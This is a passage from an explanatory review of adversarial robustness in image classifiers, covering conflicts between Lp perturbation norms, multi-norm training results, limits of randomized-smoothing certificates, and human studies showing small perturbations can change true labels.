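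They also prove a version for small rotations and shifts of an image. The features now form a grid, and the attacker can move the strong feature to any of N positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give N = 49. A classifier that relies on the strong feature fails when the attacker hides it among the weak ones. It can instead ignore those positions and rely on the weak features, whose order doesn't matter, but then the Linf attack defeats it. The average error over the two attacks is at least 1/2 minus a term proportional to 1/√N.

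The theorem is about artificial data, and Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that real data are much more complex. Its conclusion depends on the two attacks making inputs from opposite classes indistinguishable, which they probably don't do to photographs at the usual radii. If a person can still name the object after either attack, as premise 1 assumes, a classifier that always agreed with the person would resist both. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that networks are vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics that share some properties with the artificial data. If they are right, the theorem is about the features that current networks use and doesn't set a limit for all classifiers.

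A model that resists two kinds of change separately can still fail when an attacker mixes them, using a share β of one budget and 1 − β of the other. Against a linear classifier, mixing two Lp attacks does no more damage than the stronger attack alone, because the damage from the mixture is a weighted average of the damage from each. Mixing Linf noise with rotations and shifts does more damage than either alone, even against linear classifiers on these data. The networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained against both kinds of attack followed the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, mixing Linf and L1 changes lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%, while mixing Linf changes with rotations and shifts lowered it from 65.7% to 56.0%. On MNIST, mixing Linf changes with rotations lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%.

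### How much carries over in trained networks

The conflict between Linf and L1 is much milder on CIFAR-10 than in the theorem. Tramèr and Boneh used an Linf radius of 4/255 and an L1 radius of about 7.8. A network trained only against Linf changes kept 71.0% accuracy under Linf but 16.4% under L1. One trained only against L1 changes kept 66.2% under L1 and 53.4% under Linf. They trained a third network on whichever of the two attacks did more damage to each image, and it classified 61.1% of images correctly under both. Without any conflict, a single network could reach both 71.0% under Linf and 66.2% under L1, and so could classify up to 66.2% of images correctly under both attacks. The third network was about five percentage points below that limit.

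The same method did much worse on MNIST, which is usually the easier dataset. Networks trained separately against each type of perturbation had accuracies of 91.1% under Linf, 78.5% under L1 and 71.8% under L2. When an attacker could choose any of the three, accuracy was 52.4% for a network trained against the worst of them and 49.9% for one trained on all three together.

Part of this failure comes from the attacks used in training. Most MNIST pixels are exactly 0. A network trained against Linf changes of 0.3 learns a first layer that mostly ignores a pixel until its value passes 0.3, so the Linf attack can't activate it. An L1 or L2 attack can raise a few pixels past 0.3, but the gradient is zero below that point, so it can't be used to choose which pixels to raise. The Linf-trained network kept 78.1% accuracy under a gradient-based L2 attack and 14.0% under an attack that doesn't use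 gradients. The networks trained on all three norms learned the same thresholding, so the attacks used in their training overestimated their L1 and L2 robustness. The result of about 50% therefore reflects these weak attacks as well as any conflict between the three norms.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, studied more kinds of change and a range of radii for each. They trained networks on 100 classes of ImageNet and tested them with 32 attacks of five types: L1, L2, Linf, changes to the values that JPEG compression stores, and elastic deformation, which smoothly warps the image. Each attack had to make the network give a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing any error.

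Training against strong elastic deformations generally made networks more accurate under strong elastic attacks and less accurate under all the other types, so training for robustness to one kind of change can reduce robustness to another. Compared with Linf training, L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy under Linf attacks but higher accuracy under every other type. This held at every radius where Linf training helped at all. It is some evidence that L2 is the better norm to train on when the attack is unknown, although Linf is more common.

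Kang and colleagues also showed that the choice of radii can distort such a comparison. When they shortened the ranges of radii so that the attacks no longer had comparable strength, L1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than in the full results. They recommend starting each range at a radius where training against the attack hardly affects ordinary accuracy, and ending it where the attack either confuses people or substantially reduces the accuracy of even networks trained against it.

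A later leaderboard, *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), ranks 16 defended CIFAR-10 models across nine attack types at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in all. The types include changes bounded by the three common norms, colour shifts, small movements of pixels and elastic deformation. For each attack, a model's score is its accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a small network trained specifically against that attack. This makes scores comparable across attacks of very different difficulty.

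The ranking depends on whether a reader takes the average score or the worst one:

| Place | By average score | By worst score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trained on L1, L2 and Linf, extra data (67.76) | Perceptual training with an added penalty (3.30) |
| 2 | Trained on L2, synthetic data (65.44) | Perceptual training (3.04) |
| 3 | Trained on L1, L2 and Linf (63.54) | Regularised, with no training attacks (2.47) |

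Perceptual training limits the size of a perturbation using a learned measure of visual similarity. The three models with the best worst-case scores rank fourth, fifth and sixth by average score, and they have the lowest accuracy on unaltered images, about 72%. The model ranked second by average was trained against L2 perturbations. A version from the same project trained against Linf ranks seventh, but it would almost certainly rank above the L2 version on an ordinary Linf leaderboard.

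A worst score of 3.30 means that the best model's accuracy was less than 3.3% under at least one of the 180 attacks, while random guessing among ten classes would give 10%. It was possible to resist that attack, because the score compares the model with a network trained for it, and that network was at least 30 times more accurate. But each of these networks was trained for only one attack, so the comparison doesn't show that a single model could do well on all of them.

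Some of the usual ways to improve robustness don't reliably help against several kinds of attack. In *MultiRobustBench*, smaller networks generally scored higher than larger ones after perceptual training. Extra data raised the average score but left the worst score about the same. Longer training also raised the average score, but it lowered the worst score because accuracy under elastic attacks fell.

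### Training one model against several norms

A developer can try to add robustness that doesn't carry over by itself. Croce and Hein showed that this can take surprisingly little extra training. They took networks that were already robust to attacks in one norm and trained them for three more passes through the training data for CIFAR-10 and one more for ImageNet. For each batch of images, they randomly chose an L1 or an Linf attack, with a higher chance of choosing the norm that had the higher error so far. They left out L2 attacks because the linear argument above suggests that robustness to L1 and Linf attacks covers L2 as well.

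The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly under each norm and under all three, for networks originally trained against Linf. The CIFAR-10 radii are the usual ones, and the ImageNet radii are 4/255 for Linf, 2 for L2 and 255 for L1.

| Network | Linf | L2 | L1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small, before | 48.1 | 59.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, small, after | 44.3 | 68.1 | 48.7 | 42.2 |
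| CIFAR-10, large, before | 65.6 | 66.9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10, large, after | 54.3 | 78.2 | 58.3 | 51.2 |
| ImageNet, before | 41.7 | 45.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| ImageNet, after | 36.4 | 51.3 | 28.4 | 26.7 |

The improvement came with some loss of Linf robustness, as much as 11.3 points for the large CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy on unaltered images also fell, from 83.7% to 82.7% for the small CIFAR-10 network and from 72.8% to 68.0% for the ImageNet one.

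Fine-tuning an undefended network the same way didn't give competitive results, so Linf training must give a network something that also helps against L1 changes, even though its L1 accuracy is very low before fine-tuning. For the small CIFAR-10 network, three passes of fine-tuning were about as good as training from scratch with the same method, which gave 42.4% under all three norms. The best method that Croce and Hein trained from scratch gave 44.0%, but needed almost three times as much computation per pass.

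The norms still conflict. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned the large network against L1 alone, its L1 accuracy reached 70.2%, but its Linf accuracy fell from 65.6% to 33.9%. If one network could match the best specialist of that size under every norm, it could classify up to 65.6% of images correctly under all three attacks. The network they fine-tuned for robustness to all three reached 51.2%. Longer training might close some of that gap.

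The rows marked "before" are the relevant ones for premise 2, because they describe networks as a leaderboard would list them. A buyer who saw only the 65.6% would have no warning of the 8.1%. Talluri (2026) gives a much smaller estimate of this gap in *Auto-ART*, but it is not a reliable estimate of the loss at the usual radii. For ten models from the Linf leaderboard, Talluri reports that accuracy under the worst norm was on average 23.5 points below accuracy under Linf, and accuracy averaged over norms was 12.3 points below. The ten appear to include the large network that Croce and Hein tested, for which they found a fall of 57.5 points. Talluri used L1 radii from 1 to 10 and a single L1 attack, which may explain much of the difference. The abstract of *Auto-ART* also describes 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but that gap is 11.2 points in the paper's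 own experiments.

More recent methods have improved accuracy under all three norms by a few points. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which sends each image to a suitable mix of specialised sub-networks, reports 18.23% on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR, against 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods. On 100 classes of ImageNet, it reports 39.65% against 37.52%.

Comparing such figures between papers is risky, because "union" accuracy depends on the radii and the definition. *S2O* (2026) reports the best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two sets of radii, one with an Linf radius of 2/255 and the other with an L2 radius of 1.5. Neither set matches Croce and Hein's. *Generalist++* (2025) defines union robustness as the average of Linf and L2 accuracy. By that definition, the large CIFAR-10 network would have scored 66% before fine-tuning, when it classified only 8.1% of images correctly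 under all three attacks.

### Attacks that the developer did not foresee

A developer can't train against every kind of change, so it matters whether training on several norms also helps against other attacks. Croce and Hein tested CIFAR-10 networks against eight such attacks, including patches, altered picture frames, fog, snow and elastic deformation. Their network trained on both L1 and Linf classified 15.9% of images correctly under all eight, compared with 8.6% for the best network trained on a single norm and 2.0% for the one trained on Linf alone. Most images therefore still failed under at least one attack. Norm training also lowered accuracy under the fog attack, from 47.3% for an undefended network to 36.0% for the Linf-trained network and 34.8% for the one trained on both norms.

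*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) measured how training against each of 21 attacks affected robustness to the others, starting from an Linf-trained CIFAR-10 network. Training against Lp changes improved robustness to most semantic attacks, which alter properties such as colour or orientation, but training against most semantic attacks tended to reduce Lp robustness. Summed over all pairs of attacks, the effect on robustness was negative.

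There is some theory about when robustness should extend to an unforeseen attack. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022), consider a developer who trains on an allowed set S and an attacker who uses a larger set T that contains it. They split the network into a feature extractor h and a final classifier. The variation of h over a set is the largest distance between the features of any two allowed copies of an image, averaged over images:

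$$V(h,T)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2\right]$$

If the features change little across T, the final classifier receives nearly the same input for every allowed copy, so its loss can't rise much. The increase in loss from S to T is at most a constant times V(h,T).

The developer can't measure V(h,T) without knowing T, so the theory assumes an expansion function, which limits variation over T given variation over S. When one exists, making the features steadier over S also limits the damage over T. Dai and colleagues prove that one exists between any two Lp budgets if the feature extractor is linear and doesn't stretch some directions enormously more than others. They also show that in general none exists if S contains only the original image, because a network's behaviour at one point doesn't limit its behaviour nearby.

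For real networks, they estimated the expansion from 315 saved versions of a CIFAR-10 model for each training norm. Variation over Linf changes of 8/255 covered variation over L2 changes of 0.5 with an expansion factor of 1.00, while the factor in the other direction was 16.12. This fits the accuracies of the Linf-trained and L2-trained models in the previous section.

Dai and colleagues then added a penalty on variation to adversarial training. For a network trained against Linf changes of 8/255, accuracy under a combination of larger Linf and L2 changes, pixel movements and colour shifts rose from 2.48% to 12.59%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 82.83% to 72.91%. They say that their bounds can be very loose and that they don't know whether an expansion function exists for neural networks in general. The theory explains why steadier features should help, but developers can't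 use it to predict how a given network will do against an attack nobody has tried.

### Why a certificate depends on the norm

Certificates avoid the problem of weak attacks, but they too apply to a particular norm. The main method that works for large networks is randomized smoothing. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every value, the vote can't change under any perturbation with an L2 length below

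$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here p_A is the probability of the leading label on a noisy copy, p_B is the probability of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The probabilities are estimated from samples, so the certificate holds only with high confidence.

Gaussian noise suits L2 because it is the same in every direction. When an attacker shifts the image, the overlap between the distributions of noisy copies before and after the shift depends only on the shift's L2 length. If the overlap is large, the vote over those copies can't have changed much.

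Dividing a certified L2 radius by √d, where d is the number of values in the image, gives a certified Linf radius. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, half the range from black to white, and the leading label gets 99% of the votes and the runner-up 1%. The L2 radius is then 1.16, which gives an Linf radius of 5.4/255 on a CIFAR-10 image. An ImageNet picture with 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the Linf radius falls to 0.8/255, less than the smallest step that the image file can store. Certifying 8/255 there with the same votes would require noise with a standard deviation more than five times the full range of a pixel value, which would make the picture unrecognizable.

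Three papers from 2020 show that changing the shape of the noise can't help much with Linf. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) consider noise drawn independently for each input value from the same symmetric, continuous distribution. They prove that the largest Linf radius anyone can certify with such noise shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, where d is the number of input values.

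The argument uses a classifier that looks only at the sum of all d input values. Independent noise with standard deviation σ on each value largely cancels in the sum, so the sum's standard deviation is only σ√d. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the same direction shifts the sum by εd. When ε is around σ/√d, this shift is as large as the noise and the vote flips. A real network may be nothing like this classifier, but the certificate still has to cover it, because both could produce the same vote shares.

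Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption of independence. They show that for noise to give an Linf guarantee for every base classifier, its variance must grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the values. Since pixel values have a fixed range, the noise eventually obscures the image as d grows. Their proof also implies that dividing the L2 radius by √d is close to the best that smoothing can do.

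*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) gives the most general limit. If the certificate uses only the probabilities of the labels, smoothing can't certify useful accuracy at Linf radii much above 1/√d. This holds for any noise distribution, even one chosen separately for each image.

L1 does not have this problem with dimension. Yang and colleagues used uniform noise to certify 70% of CIFAR-10 images at an L1 radius of 0.5 and 18% at a radius of 4. Better training raised the figure at radius 4 to 33%. Both radii are well below the 12 that attack-based tests use.

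All three results limit what can be proved from vote shares alone, so a smoothed network may be more robust to Linf changes than its certificate shows. They also don't rule out stronger certificates that use more information, such as the network's weights. Methods like this existed in 2020, but Yang and colleagues noted that they did not scale to networks of practical size.

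## When a small change alters the right answer

If a change within the perturbation budget alters the right answer, a model can gain a point for a wrong answer or lose one for a right answer.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish two kinds of failure. In a sensitivity example, the model's answer changes but the human label does not. This is the ordinary adversarial example. In an invariance example, the human label changes but the model's answer does not. Let f(x) be the model's answer and O(x) the label people would give, with ⊥ standing for a picture that people can't label. For a copy x′ within distance ε of a picture x that the model got right,

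$$\text{sensitivity: } f(x')\ne f(x),\; O(x')=O(x)\qquad\quad \text{invariance: } f(x')=f(x),\; O(x')\notin\{O(x),\bot\}$$

The same limit on perturbation size can allow some changes that alter the right answer and others that alter only the model's answer. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 from MNIST into a 5 by changing 20 of its 784 pixels, and models with too much invariance still classified it as a 3. Some papers use a budget of 25 pixels for digits, which allows that change. It also allows the changes that cut an undefended network's accuracy to 0%, most of which presumably leave the digit readable. A model that ignores every change of this size avoids those errors, but it will also keep its original answer when the digit has become a different one.

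The ⊥ in the definition excludes pictures that no longer show anything. Borji (2026) studied such pictures in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altering CIFAR-10 photographs until they looked like coloured noise while the model still gave the same answer with almost full confidence. A second network recognised only 48.5% of the most heavily altered ones, and a pilot study with five people also found a large gap between people and the model. The changes had an L2 length of about 16, compared with the usual test radius of 0.5, so they don't count against premise 1.

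### Why no radius is right for a distance that misranks

Tramèr and colleagues start with a photograph of a goldfinch. Pasting a pineapple over the bird changes the photograph by an L2 distance of 19, but random noise at the same distance is invisible. L2 distance therefore wrongly ranks slightly stronger noise as a larger change than the pineapple, even though the noisy picture still shows a goldfinch.

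For any picture x with label y, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives it a different label:

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\Delta\| : O(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}$$

If the distance misranks changes to x, some harmless change is larger than ε*. If a developer makes the model robust only up to a radius below ε*, the model may still fail on that harmless change, because it lies outside the allowed set. If the radius is above ε*, the set includes the label-changing edit, and a model that is robust on the whole set must get that edit wrong. Setting a separate radius for each picture doesn't help, because the misranking occurs among changes to a single picture.

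Above ε*, the error is unavoidable, but below ε*, the model only lacks a guarantee against the harmless change and might still resist it.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a better distance, one that never misranks images, is as hard as solving the classification task itself. With such a distance for handwritten digits, someone could keep one labelled example of each digit and give any new image the label of the nearest example. That label would always be right, because the example of the correct digit must be closer than the other nine. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, one can define a distance that never misranks by setting it to 0 if the classifier gives two images the same label and 1 otherwise.

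Anyone who could specify the ideal set of allowed perturbations would already have the classifier they wanted to test. The lemma doesn't rule out distances that misrank less often than pixel norms, such as those that networks learn from human judgements.

### Digits that people relabelled

Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that makes label-changing edits to find out how often they fit within the budgets that papers use. For each digit, it slightly rotates, shifts, shears and resizes training images of other digits, then picks the closest match. For L0, it then groups the differing pixels into clusters and keeps only those needed to make the new digit convincing, which halves the number of changed pixels on average. For Linf, it moves every pixel towards the target image as far as the radius allows.

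The program altered 100 randomly chosen test digits for L0 and 100 for each Linf radius. One researcher also altered 50 by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An edit counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| Budget | Made by | People switched label |
|---|---|---|
| L0, typically 25 pixels | program | 55% |
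| Linf, 0.3 | program | 21% |
| Linf, 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| Linf, 0.4 | program | 37% |
| Linf, 0.4 | hand | 88% |

The jump from 26% to 88% between two fairly close radii makes sense given how dark the strokes can be. If blank is 0 and ink is 1, an attacker with a radius of 0.3 can fade an existing stroke to 0.7 and draw a new one at 0.3, so the original is still much darker. At 0.4, the two strokes have values of 0.6 and 0.4, and it is much harder to tell which one belongs to the digit.

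On the L0 images that people had relabelled, an undefended network agreed with people 80% of the time, while five defended models agreed between 27% and 58% of the time. On the relabelled images at Linf 0.4, the undefended network agreed on 51% and the defended models on 8% to 27%. At Linf 0.3, the undefended network agreed on 33% and two models designed to resist Linf changes agreed on none, though this comparison covers a few dozen images at most.

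One of those two models, Binary-ABS, has a robust accuracy of 60% at Linf 0.4 by the standard test. It correctly classified 8% of the relabelled images within that radius.

Adversarial training had the same effect in a controlled comparison of networks with the same architecture. Those trained at larger Linf radii agreed with people less often. This side effect also appeared at perturbation sizes where the training gave little protection. A network trained at radius 0.2 was only 6% accurate under an ordinary attack at 0.3, but it did worse than an undefended network on invariance examples at 0.3 and above.

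### A valid proof of a wrong answer

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a certified model. Its developers had proved that it classifies at least 87% of MNIST test digits correctly under every Linf change up to 0.4. The model gave the original label to 96% of the 100 images that the program made at that radius. It agreed with people on 63% of these 100 images according to the paper's detailed results, or 60% according to its introduction. It agreed with people on 12% of the 50 hand-made images.

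The proof is correct. It shows that f(x′) = y for every x′ in the allowed set, where y is the label of the original digit. This holds regardless of which digit people see in x′. If the set contains an image that people read as another digit, the proof guarantees that the model misclassifies that image.

The figures fit this explanation closely. People switched labels on 88% of the hand-made images, and the model disagreed with them on 88%, as it would if it had never changed its answer. If those 50 digits are typical, 88% of all digits have a label-changing edit. Since 87% have certificates, at least 75% must have both. The model's accuracy against an attacker who can use either kind of example would then be at most 25%.

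Tramèr and colleagues use a small artificial problem to explain how a network can learn to be this unresponsive and still score well on ordinary test digits. The true label depends only on the sign of a feature with the value +½ or −½. A second feature, with the value +1 or −1, has almost nothing to do with the label in general but nearly always matches it in the cleaned-up data used for training and testing. A classifier that uses only the second feature is accurate on that data and withstands any Linf change up to 0.99. But a change of just over ½ to the first feature flips the true label, while the classifier's prediction stays the same.

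MNIST seems to have features like this. The number of pixels above half brightness is a fairly good sign of an 8 in that dataset, and Linf changes of 0.4 barely affect its usefulness, but nobody would define an 8 that way. The digits are also centred and straightened, so the ambiguous shapes that would expose the shortcut rarely occur. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training attacks made the networks' labels match people's more often, but networks trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended one.

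### The ceiling on CIFAR-10

A Linf radius of 0.4 is 102/255, far larger than the 8/255 that researchers use for colour photographs. Premise 1 should be much more likely to hold at 8/255, but *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) found that it still fails often enough to affect the best models' scores.

Their strongest CIFAR-10 network, trained with 300 million synthetic pictures, reached 73.71% robust accuracy. To see how far more computing could take this, they trained networks of 6 to 316 million weights on datasets of different sizes and qualities, and fitted a formula for the loss. With perfectly realistic synthetic pictures, it reduces to

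$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms approach zero, leaving only E, which corresponds to a maximum accuracy of about 90%. Reaching that accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

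The researchers then examined the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their network got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled each one and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people later labelled the originals too. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked pictures correctly, the three people averaged 90.46% accuracy over the whole attacked test set, close to the predicted ceiling. Their average on the 2,629 alone was about 64%.

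Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that about a tenth of the attacked pictures no longer fit their labels, which is probably a little high. The three people were on average 25% less accurate on the attacked pictures than on the originals, which implies that they also misread more than a tenth of the originals. Some CIFAR-10 photographs are so coarse that they are hard to recognise even before an attack. Bartoldson and colleagues also used a stricter rule for calling a picture invalid. A picture still counted as valid if two of the four labellers got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 pictures were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set.

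Some of the invalid pictures show nothing clear. In the other 39%, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong label, typically because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class. These aren't invariance examples, since the model's answer changed along with the human label. The model's answer counted as an error even though it matched the one most people gave. The failure of premise 1 therefore makes a robust model look worse than it is, the opposite of its effect on MNIST.

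Attacks on weaker models rarely reveal this problem, because faint noise can fool an undefended network without altering the object. A robust network resists such noise, so fooling it requires changing features that people also use. Earlier experiments that Bartoldson and colleagues review are consistent with this explanation. Changes computed on robust networks fooled people more easily, while changes computed on ordinary networks fooled them only when they had little time to look.

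*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a similar case. A lecture audience saw two pictures, each altered by at most 8/255, and a short list of possible classes. They agreed with the model's supposedly wrong answers, calling the picture of a house a road and the picture of a sea a mountain. Fort had designed the defence under attack and chose the pictures, so this shows only that such cases exist.

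Given these findings, a perfect score is no longer a sensible goal for robustness on CIFAR-10. The 727 invalid pictures are all within 8/255 of their originals, so any model with a robust accuracy above 92.73% must give the old label to at least one of them. But removing the invalid pictures hardly changes the gap between the model and people. The model scores 73.71% and people score 90.46% on all the pictures, compared with 79.49% and 96.46% on the valid ones. Both gaps are about 17 percentage points, so the problem is still unsolved when people are the standard.

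The match between the predicted ceiling and the human score is suggestive but not strong evidence. The ceiling comes from extending a curve far beyond any network yet trained, and it assumes one family of architectures and one training method. The human score comes from three people who worked on the project, and nobody checked whether they would label the other 7,371 pictures correctly.

The 73.71% is still the record. RobustBench ranked this network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, first in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists it first. The 75.28% that Bunzel gives for the most robust model is MeanSparse's score under AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard set of attacks. MeanSparse adds an operation to the same network, and an attack adapted to that operation lowered its score to 73.10%, which puts it second.

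### What people notice

Other studies test whether norms match the differences that people see. Many researchers have assumed that they do. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, found that 27 of the 32 papers they reviewed used pixel norms. About half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, and the rest either assumed a good match with perception or gave no reason. Sen, Zhu and colleagues also ran their own experiment, as did Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* and Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*.

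| Study | People | Task | Best-fitting measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sen and colleagues | 42 | Strengthen a change until it is just noticeable | L3, though no norm fitted |
| Fezza and colleagues | 18 | Rate 360 attacked photographs beside the originals | MAD, an image-quality formula |
| Salamati and colleagues | 20 | Pick the 5 images closest to a source from up to 20 | None; choices could differ from L1 |

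Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed all the attention checks. Each person saw three photographs and ten kinds of change, two from real attacks. If people judged differences by some norm, every just-noticeable change to a photograph would have the same size under that norm. For the panda photograph, the typical L1 size of a just-noticeable change was 1,068,581 for one attack and 8,928 for 96 scattered pixels.

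They also found a way to test all the norms at once. If a change moves s colour values by the same amount a, its size is

$$\|\delta\|_p=a\,s^{1/p}$$

An Lp norm doesn't depend on where the changes are, so changing the same number of values by the same amount gives the same norm, whatever p is. On the cat photograph, people noticed a change to 288 red values around the eyes at a median of 37 steps out of 255. When the 288 values were scattered at random, the median was 62. No choice of p can account for this difference in how noticeable the changes were.

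L2 did somewhat better in a study by Fezza and colleagues, who applied six attacks at five strengths to 12 photographs and compared people's average ratings with 18 measures. The correlation was 0.977 for MAD, 0.914 for L2, 0.885 for L0 and 0.517 for Linf. L2 does better still if only the order of the images matters, at 0.958 against 0.973 for MAD. Linf, the most common norm in robustness tests, ranked last among the 18 measures either way. L2 probably did better here than in the experiment of Sen and colleagues because all the changes came from attacks, and most attacks spread their noise over the whole picture, which makes the location of the changes matter less.

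People can also see changes at 8/255, the usual CIFAR-10 radius. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), participants correctly identified altered pictures more than half the time at 4/255 and over 80% of the time at 8/255.

These results all concern whether people notice a change, and a noticeable change may not affect the label, as with the moustache on the cat. So the studies undermine the claim that a norm budget keeps changes imperceptible, but they don't show how often a label changes within that budget. The evidence on labels comes from the experiments with digits and CIFAR-10, and from an earlier study that Sen and colleagues describe, in which people could assign different classes to two altered thumbnails at the same distance from the original.

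### How far the criticism reaches

A defender of norm budgets can reply that the radius just needs to be small, which is mostly right for testing. The pasted pineapple had an L2 length of 19, while tests on ImageNet often use a radius of 2. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, the invalid pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues found came from about 7% of the test set, so premise 1 appears to hold for most photographs.

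A small radius has its own drawback, since it leaves out harmless changes that are large under the norm, such as a line drawn across a digit, which caused a robust network to fail in tests by Gilmer and colleagues. A small radius also doesn't entirely prevent unresponsiveness. Tramèr and colleagues found that even digit networks trained at radii below 0.1 handled invariance examples worse than an undefended network did. Those examples lay well outside the training radius, so testing at that radius would not have revealed the problem.

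Another reply is that a test can rank models correctly without being perfect. This is convincing for large differences, such as the record holder's lead of about 20 points over the average defended CIFAR-10 model, which is too big to be explained by 7% of the pictures. But those pictures could easily account for the 0.61 points between first and second place.

On digits, the ranking of models depends on which kind of failure a tester counts, because the models with the best standard robustness scores tend to agree least with people on invariance examples. The undefended network is still not a better choice, because its accuracy under ordinary attacks at 0.3 is 0%. An attacker who can use either kind of example would defeat it every time.

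The most dramatic results, the 88% and the 12%, also come from the largest radius and the simplest dataset. Tramèr and colleagues concede that MNIST can be a poor choice for studying adversarial examples. They used it because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved robustness at large radii, and they predicted that the same tradeoff would appear elsewhere once models became robust enough. The CIFAR-10 study partly supports them, since labels change within the standard budget. But it examined only pictures that the network got wrong, and any invariance examples would be near pictures that the network got right.

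## Budgets based on perception and meaning

Moving an object slightly does not change its label, but the change can be very large when measured by a pixel norm. Suppose a CIFAR-10 picture shows a white square, 16 pixels wide, on a black background, and an attacker shifts it three pixels to the right. Three columns of 16 pixels turn black on the left of the square and three turn white on the right. This changes 288 colour values, each by the full range of 1, so the L2 length of the change is √288, or about 17. The usual test radius is 0.5, and the changes that turned Borji's photographs into coloured noise had a length of about 16.

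Researchers have tried to replace pixel norms with budgets that are closer to what people see or mean. They call many of these "semantic", a word that covers three different ideas:

- An edit can keep the meaning of the picture, as a slight rotation does.
- An edit can follow a meaningful attribute, such as lighting or hair colour. This keeps the label only if the task doesn't depend on the attribute. New hair colour shouldn't matter to a classifier that identifies people, but it changes the right answer for one that sorts them by hair colour.
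- An attacker can submit any input at all, provided people agree on its label. There need not be an original picture.

A perceptual budget limits how different the altered picture looks from the original. The printed toaster sticker exceeds this budget because anyone can see it, but it is acceptable if any input is allowed.

### Limiting the settings of an edit

The simplest replacement for a pixel norm limits the settings of an editing tool. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, a paper they revised in 2023, wrote 19 attacks in this form. A function A takes the picture x and a list of settings δ, and the allowed set is

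$$S(x)=\{A(x,\delta) : \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\}$$

There is still a norm, but it applies to the settings and not to the pixels. These are some of the medium-strength limits for ImageNet:

| Edit | What the attacker sets | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | The values that the compressed file stores | 3/255 each |
| Colour | Hue, saturation and brightness | 0.03 each |
| Blur | How far each pixel moves towards a blurred copy | 0.3 each |
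| Pixelation | How coarse each block of the picture becomes | L2 length 5 |
| Snow | The intensity of each snowflake | L2 length 15 |

The limits have no common scale. A blur of 0.3 isn't ten times as strong as a colour change of 0.03, so a tester needs another way to make the attacks comparable.

Attacks that use an image generator have the same form. A generator G turns a list of numbers z, called a latent code, into a picture, and the attacker may add a change δ of size up to ε to the code, producing G(z + δ). A small change might brighten a face or turn it into someone else's, depending on the direction and the generator, so the distance has no fixed meaning. Kaufmann and colleagues avoided generators because such attacks are often hard to bound and can be unstable.

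### Rotations and shifts

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) limited the attacker to rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture's width, which is three pixels on CIFAR-10. A 30-degree rotation is easy to see, so this budget represents changes that keep the correct label, even if people notice them.

The attacker chooses only three numbers: an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. Engstrom and colleagues tried every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, 775 in total. The attack lowered an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.6% to 2.8%, and an ImageNet network's from 76.0% to 31.4%. Padding the pictures so that nothing was cut off at the edges did not remove the vulnerability.

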